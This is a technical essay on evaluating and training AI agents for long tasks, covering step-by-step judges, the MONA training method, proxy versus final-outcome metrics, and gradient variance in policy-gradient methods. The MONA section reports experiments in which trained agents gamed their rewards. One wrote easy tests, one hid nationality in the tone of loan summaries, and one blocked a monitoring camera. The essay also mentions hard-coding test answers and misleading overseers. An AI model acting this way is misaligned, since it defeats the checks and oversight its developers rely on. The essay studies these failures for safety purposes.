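The examiner can also have a judge, either a person or another model, rate each decision when the agent makes it. The judge could rate each step by how much it raises or lowers the expected final result, assuming that a fixed reference policy finishes the task. If the ratings are accurate, their expected total equals the agent's expected return minus the reference policy's, so ranking agents by expected total rating gives the correct order. Random errors by the judge add noise, but the ranking can reverse if the judge consistently overrates one agent's style.

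*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes a safety argument for training on such ratings. An agent rewarded for final results may learn to take early steps that make later evaluation easier to cheat, and people may not notice. The paper's method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up a later exploit. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the value of each step in advance.

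They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision in the training data. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and with MONA it did not.
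- In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes.

In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps the agent optimized for. Longer horizons made the exploit more likely, but when the overseer's judgments were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without the exploit. A strict limit on the horizon removes the influence of rewards beyond it, whereas discounting only reduces the influence of distant rewards.

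The protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the ratings. Farquhar and colleagues also tried rating loan summaries by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary.

They acknowledge that an agent trained this way will usually earn less measured reward and may never learn good strategies that people can't recognize in advance. Their example is "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts took for a mistake until after the game. The method also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers, or remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about a step's value. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

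To test a judge, the examiner should have it rate the steps without access to the results, then compare the agents' total ratings with their final outcomes. The examiner needs a final outcome that the agents can't influence, such as the separate tests, because in the programming experiment a comparison with the measured final reward would have favored the wrong agent. Adjusting the judge until its ratings match the outcomes would bring back some of the outcome information that MONA excludes.

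### Are final outcomes the only safe test?

One view is that only final outcomes resist gaming. An owner wants a profitable shop or a working compiler, and an agent could do well on any substitute measure without producing either. The lookup-table compiler supports this view. Every short measure also has to be checked against long outcomes at some point, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

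The opposing view is that final outcomes are too noisy and arrive too late to guide development. A team that waits a year for each result can make very few improvements, and if the standard error is twice the true gap between two policies, the team will choose the wrong one nearly a third of the time. An agent can also game final outcomes if it can influence how they are measured. The highest scores in the flight-delay task came from runs that broke the rules, and ordinary training on final reward produced the exploits in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

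Final outcomes are harder to game than short measures, as long as the agent can't affect the measurement. They are most useful for checking short measures and for choosing among finalists, when few candidates are left and a mistake would have serious consequences.

The examiner can also use both measures in one decision. In the example with a gap of 2 points, the best weighted combination picks the better agent 90% of the time if the errors are independent, compared with 88% for the short measure alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives such weights for experiments at Netflix, where the long-run goal was to increase plays and clicks were a more sensitive short measure. The best combination gave clicks 52% of the weight with 5 million users per group, but only about 10% with 25 million. In simulations, decisions based on the short measure alone produced more false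 positives as experiments grew, unless the two measures were perfectly aligned.

These weights come from past experiments, so they don't protect against a new agent that exploits the short measure in a new way. It also takes many comparisons to establish that a short measure agrees with the long outcome. Even if it correctly ranks 20 independent pairs of agents whose long-run order is known, it could still reverse up to about 14% of such pairs, at 95% confidence. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) proposes judging a short measure by the quality of the decisions it leads to. For the shop, that means recording how much final profit the owner loses by following the short measure.

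## What the noise does to training on final outcomes

Reinforcement learning on final outcomes makes far more, but smaller, selections than an examiner comparing finished agents, because each episode's result reinforces or discourages every action in it, including those that had no effect.

Zhang's (2026) survey of ways to credit individual actions, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per software problem. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of correct actions afterwards get the same penalty as the mistake.

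### The estimator and its variance

Let u(t) be the change to the policy's parameters that makes the action at step t more likely. In mathematical terms, it is the gradient of the logarithm of that action's probability. REINFORCE estimates from one episode how to change the policy:

g = (R − b) × [u(1) + u(2) + … + u(H)].

R is the return, and b is a *baseline*, a reference value such as the average return. Averaged over many episodes, g points along the *policy gradient*, the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

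At each step, u(t) averages to zero over the actions the policy might take. The terms for different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their average squared lengths add up. If each has an average squared length of v and most actions have little effect on the return, the variance of g is approximately

H × v × (variance of R).

With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed success rate, the variance of the gradient estimate g grows in proportion to H, the number of actions credited. If the variance of the return also grows in proportion to H, the variance of g grows in proportion to H².

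Learning depends on the size of this noise relative to the average of g. Suppose a shopkeeper tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between a discount and full price. Discount days earn 15 dollars on average and full-price days earn 5, and independent luck varies each day's earnings with a standard deviation of 20 dollars. The policy has one parameter, the log odds of choosing the discount. For an episode of H days, g has an average of 2.5H and a standard deviation of about 10.6H. Because both are proportional to H, the learner needs about 72 episodes before the average gradient is twice its standard error, whether an episode lasts 100 days or 400.

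If one trained agent has a steady advantage over another, it takes fewer rollouts to tell which is better as the task gets longer. Training on the final balance loses this benefit, because the balance used to judge each day's price also reflects luck on every other day.

### What baselines, groups and value functions remove

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average of g, but it can remove a lot of noise. Without one, nearly every episode in a profitable shop reinforces all its actions, and the learner has to rely on small differences in how strongly each episode reinforces them. The baseline removes the general level of the returns but leaves all the luck that makes episodes differ.

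A learned *value function*, also called a *critic*, predicts the future return from each state. The learner can then credit an action with that step's reward plus the change in predicted future return. A perfect value function removes the luck of all the other days and leaves only the luck of the day itself. For the shopkeeper, the number of episodes needed is:

| Credit given to each day's price | 100-day episodes | 400-day episodes |
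|---|---|---|
| Whole return, no baseline | 1,700 | 6,500 |
| Whole return minus its average | 72 | 72 |
| Credit from a perfect value function | 0.6 | 0.2 |

So the same increase in length makes learning harder, equally hard or easier, depending on how the learner assigns credit.

Real value functions are far from perfect. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, left them out because they found it very difficult, if not impossible, to build reliable, general ones. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the tradeoff on long tasks. PPO, a common algorithm with a value function, trains stably but slowly because it must first train the value function, while with the alternative that lacks one, reward often collapses suddenly.

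That alternative is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the learner subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose the shopkeeper's final balance after 100 days also varies by town, with a standard deviation of 500 dollars. With a single baseline for all towns, the learner needs about 470 episodes. With groups of eight attempts in the same town, it needs about 82, because subtracting the group's average removes the town's effect, though not the luck with customers within each attempt.

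Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its actions get a weight of 2.65, compared with 1 if half the attempts succeed. A fluke on a hard task therefore has a larger effect than an ordinary success on an easier one. When the success rate is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the group then provides no information.

Group comparison still credits or blames a correct action depending on what happens later. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) checks whether the same action in the same state is reinforced in one attempt and discouraged in another. In its experiments on simulated household tasks, 39% to 47% of the sampled attempts were partial successes, which GRPO scored the same as complete failures. A small model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most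 four steps and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. A constant failure rate per step would lower 76.7% to 59% on tasks twice as long, so the drop isn't clear evidence of noisier training.

Enough episodes will average out contradictory credit, but they won't correct errors caused by information missing from the log. If a shopkeeper offers discounts only during festivals and the log doesn't record festivals, it may be impossible to tell even whether discounts help or hurt, as Zhang proves for logs of this kind. Restoring a saved state and continuing from it both with and without the discount solves this problem.

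### Luck that averages out and luck that stays

Gradient noise doesn't produce an optimizer's curse by itself, because the learner uses every episode instead of keeping only the best. In the 100-day shop with an average-return baseline, one update from eight episodes has a standard error about one and a half times the average gradient. If the updates are small enough that the policy barely changes, nine of them together are as informative as one update from 72 episodes, so an unlucky update usually only slows training.

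The optimizer's curse applies when a developer selects a checkpoint by its score. If the developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a standard error of 2 points, and keeps the best scorer, its score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, and more training won't correct that score. Starting the next round from this checkpoint does no harm, because the others are no better, but the developer may wrongly conclude that the change made just before it was an improvement.

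Luck can also have a lasting effect on the policy if it stops the agent from trying an action. If a series of lucky full-price days reduces the probability of a discount to 0.1%, the learner needs more than 200 times as many episodes as before to detect that discounts are better. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar tendency in GRPO, which often makes a model's outputs steadily less varied during training. Large updates increase the risk, because the policy can change a lot before new episodes correct the error.

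### Reusing episodes from an older policy

Generating long episodes is slow, so developers often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the policy being trained differs from the one that produced the episodes. Zheng and colleagues point out that the text-generation software and the training software also give slightly different probabilities for the same token. In some systems, successive versions of a model generate different parts of the same response.

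Importance sampling could correct for these differences, but the weight for a whole response is a product over all its tokens, and its variance can grow exponentially with length. Developers therefore use weights that vary less and accept some bias. Suppose the new policy is 0.1% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a particular 1,000-token response. The weights at token 500 are:

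| Type of weight | Value at token 500 | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole response | 2.72 | nothing |
| Product up to this token | 1.65 | changes in later tokens |
| This token's ratio alone | 1.001 | changes in all other tokens |
| Length-normalized product | 1.001 | nearly all the change in the response's probability |

GRPO and PPO use each token's ratio alone. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that this ignores how likely the new policy is to reach that point in the text. Zheng and colleagues defend this omission as a first-order approximation. When each ratio is close to 1, the product of the ratios is close to 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. This approximation gets worse as the response gets longer. If every ratio is 1.001, it gives 1.100 instead of 1.105 over 100 tokens, 2 instead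 of 2.72 over 1,000, and 11 instead of about 22,000 over 10,000. In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so the differences partly cancel, but the two policies still have to be closer together for the approximation to hold over a longer response.

*Clipping* helps keep the policy being trained close to the policy that generated the data. In PPO and GRPO, a token stops contributing to the update once the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies has moved past a fixed limit in the direction of the update. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) contrasts this with CISPO, which keeps all tokens in the update but caps their ratios. Both methods introduce bias, because PPO and GRPO ignore some of the tokens whose probabilities have changed most, and CISPO gives them too little weight.

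*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the ratios in a response and clips whole responses instead of tokens. Without this length normalization, a few tokens could cause large swings in the weight, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits. But the normalized weight corrects very little. In the example, a response that has become 2.72 times as likely counts only 0.1% more. The method relies instead on clipping, which drops a response from the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update.

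Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose using the product up to the current token, as in per-decision importance sampling. They prove that, if the credit for each token depends only on the text so far, this product is unbiased and has lower variance than the whole product. In their experiments, they credit every token with the final reward, which also depends on later tokens that the old policy wrote. They also clip the product, with limits that widen as the square root of the token's position. The method therefore has some bias in practice, and the variance of the unclipped product still grows exponentially. The method had the best average results on mathematics problems, but the responses had at most 8,000 tokens and five rounds of running code, far less than a long agent task.

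Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on a 30-billion-parameter model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. Training was most stable when they used each batch for one update and corrected for the mismatch between the two pieces of software. When they reused batches, they needed clipping and also had to keep the same parts of the model processing each token. For long tasks, using fresh episodes is thus the safest choice but also requires the most computing.

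### Do longer tasks need more episodes?

Researchers disagree about how the amount of training needed grows with task length, partly because they study different difficulties. These include noise in the gradient, *exploration* (finding a successful sequence of actions), and *credit assignment* (working out which actions caused the result). They also measure training differently, some by episodes and others by steps. Even if the number of episodes stays constant as the task gets longer, the number of steps grows in proportion to length.

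#### Theory

Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy must grow at least polynomially with the task length H, even when the total reward always lies between 0 and 1. *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (Wang, Du et al., 2020) disproved this for tasks with a limited number of fully observed states and actions. It gives an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed grows only as a power of log H.

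The algorithm starts with a large set of candidate policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one. It evaluates all of them, mostly without running them. It stores what happened after each action in each state and combines these records into simulated episodes for other policies. It collects new episodes only when the records would run out too often. The number of candidates grows as a power of H, but the number of episodes depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

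This result covers both noise and exploration, because the algorithm has to find good actions as well as evaluate them. But the number of episodes in its guarantee grows as the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, those factors alone come to about 26 million. A language-model agent's state can include its whole transcript, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with length and the guarantee becomes useless. The result disproves a general law that longer tasks need many more episodes, but it doesn't show that the methods developers use can learn long tasks from few episodes.

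Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a better predictor of difficulty than nominal length. They analyzed 155 deterministic games and grid worlds with lengths of 10 to 200 steps. Their *effective horizon* is roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively before random play from that point can identify the best next action. It combines the depth of this search, which reflects exploration, with the number of random rollouts needed to evaluate each option. The number of rollouts reflects noise because it depends on the gap between actions relative to the scatter of the returns.

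In about two thirds of the environments, the action with the best average result under random play was also optimal, so no deeper search was necessary. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Predictions based on the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed. A long task can therefore be easy if good early actions usually lead to better results even when the agent plays badly afterwards. Running a business that earns nothing until it has made a long series of correct decisions would be harder, even if the task were the same length.

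#### The horizon length hypothesis

The *horizon length hypothesis* predicts that the computing power needed to train a model for a task grows in proportion to the length of the task's feedback loop, and also with a power of the model's size. By this rule, learning to run a company could take up to 100 million times as much computing power as learning to balance a pole. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that the rule can't be used to forecast how much computing power training will take, because horizon length is hard to measure and developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks. The review finds weak theoretical support for the hypothesis, and attributes the extra samples that long tasks need mainly to gradient variance.

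An experiment by Hilton and colleagues (2023) supports the prediction in a simple setting. According to a reply in the online discussion *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, the number of samples needed was a constant plus an amount proportional to horizon length. The experiment concerns noise from poor credit assignment, not exploration. The number of simulated days the shopkeeper needs has the same form, because each extra day adds luck to the credit given to every other day.

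In the post that started the discussion, the author doubts that length alone matters much and expects 1,000 games of tic-tac-toe with one total reward at the end to be not much harder to learn than a single game. The shop calculation supports this if difficulty is measured by the number of episodes, but each episode now contains 1,000 games. The author also notes that longer tasks can be easier when they give an agent time to correct its mistakes, as when a manager replaces a bad hire.

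#### Experiments

When an agent must get every step right to earn a reward, success can become too rare to learn from. The noise in this case comes from an exploration problem, since most episodes earn nothing. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified model of such tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is proportional to the number of episodes times the success rate. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the success rate is 33% at 5 steps and 1.2% at 20, so the learner needs about 28 times as many episodes per update to keep the same ratio. The number of episodes needed therefore grows exponentially with task length. Training on gradually longer tasks makes this growth linear, provided the agent masters each length before moving on.

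Motwani and colleagues tested this by chaining school mathematics problems, so that each answer became part of the next question. The model initially solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. After training only on chains of that length, it solved 1.5%. When it was instead trained for the same amount on gradually longer chains, it solved 9.8%.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found that long tasks can be hard even when noise and exploration are not the problem. They trained simulated robots from logs of up to a billion steps, and standard methods often stopped improving far below full success. To find out why, they built a combination lock in which a correct action moves the agent forward one state and a wrong one sends it back to the start. The lock has no random outcomes, and the logs covered every state and action.

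A value function trained one step at a time did much worse on long locks than one trained 64 steps at a time. Each one-step prediction relies on the next, so errors accumulate from the end of the task back to the beginning. Value functions remove much of the noise in the shop, but these errors bias credit assignment. Looking further ahead before relying on a prediction reduces the bias but brings back more of the return's random variation. Longer steps or dividing the task into subgoals improved results on the robot tasks, but no method fully mastered all four.

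Kim, Cho and colleagues (*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of task length on training language models. They kept the decision rules and reasoning the same and changed only the number of actions needed to finish. Longer tasks alone made training severely unstable, which they attribute to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment. Letting the agent bundle several steps into one action, or giving it subgoals, made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

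The experiment doesn't show how much of the instability comes from noise, because adding steps both lowers the success rate and spreads the final reward over more actions. Training with larger batches at each length would help separate the two effects, since more episodes per batch reduce gradient noise but do little for an agent that almost never tries the right actions.

Kim and colleagues also found that models trained on shorter versions did better on longer ones. Other developers start with short episodes. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research agent with a low limit on tool calls and gradually raises it to 75 turns, because long episodes early in training mostly add useless actions after the agent has gone wrong. The best limit depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a longer fixed limit helped on tasks that involve several apps, but it hurt results and made training unstable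 on a benchmark of tool calls.

Kim and colleagues' tasks require the same decision rules at every length, so short versions are good practice for long ones. In some other tasks, the best decision depends on the length. For example, Agent C's 300-dollar freezer takes 75 days to pay for itself, so training on 25-day episodes would teach an agent not to buy it.
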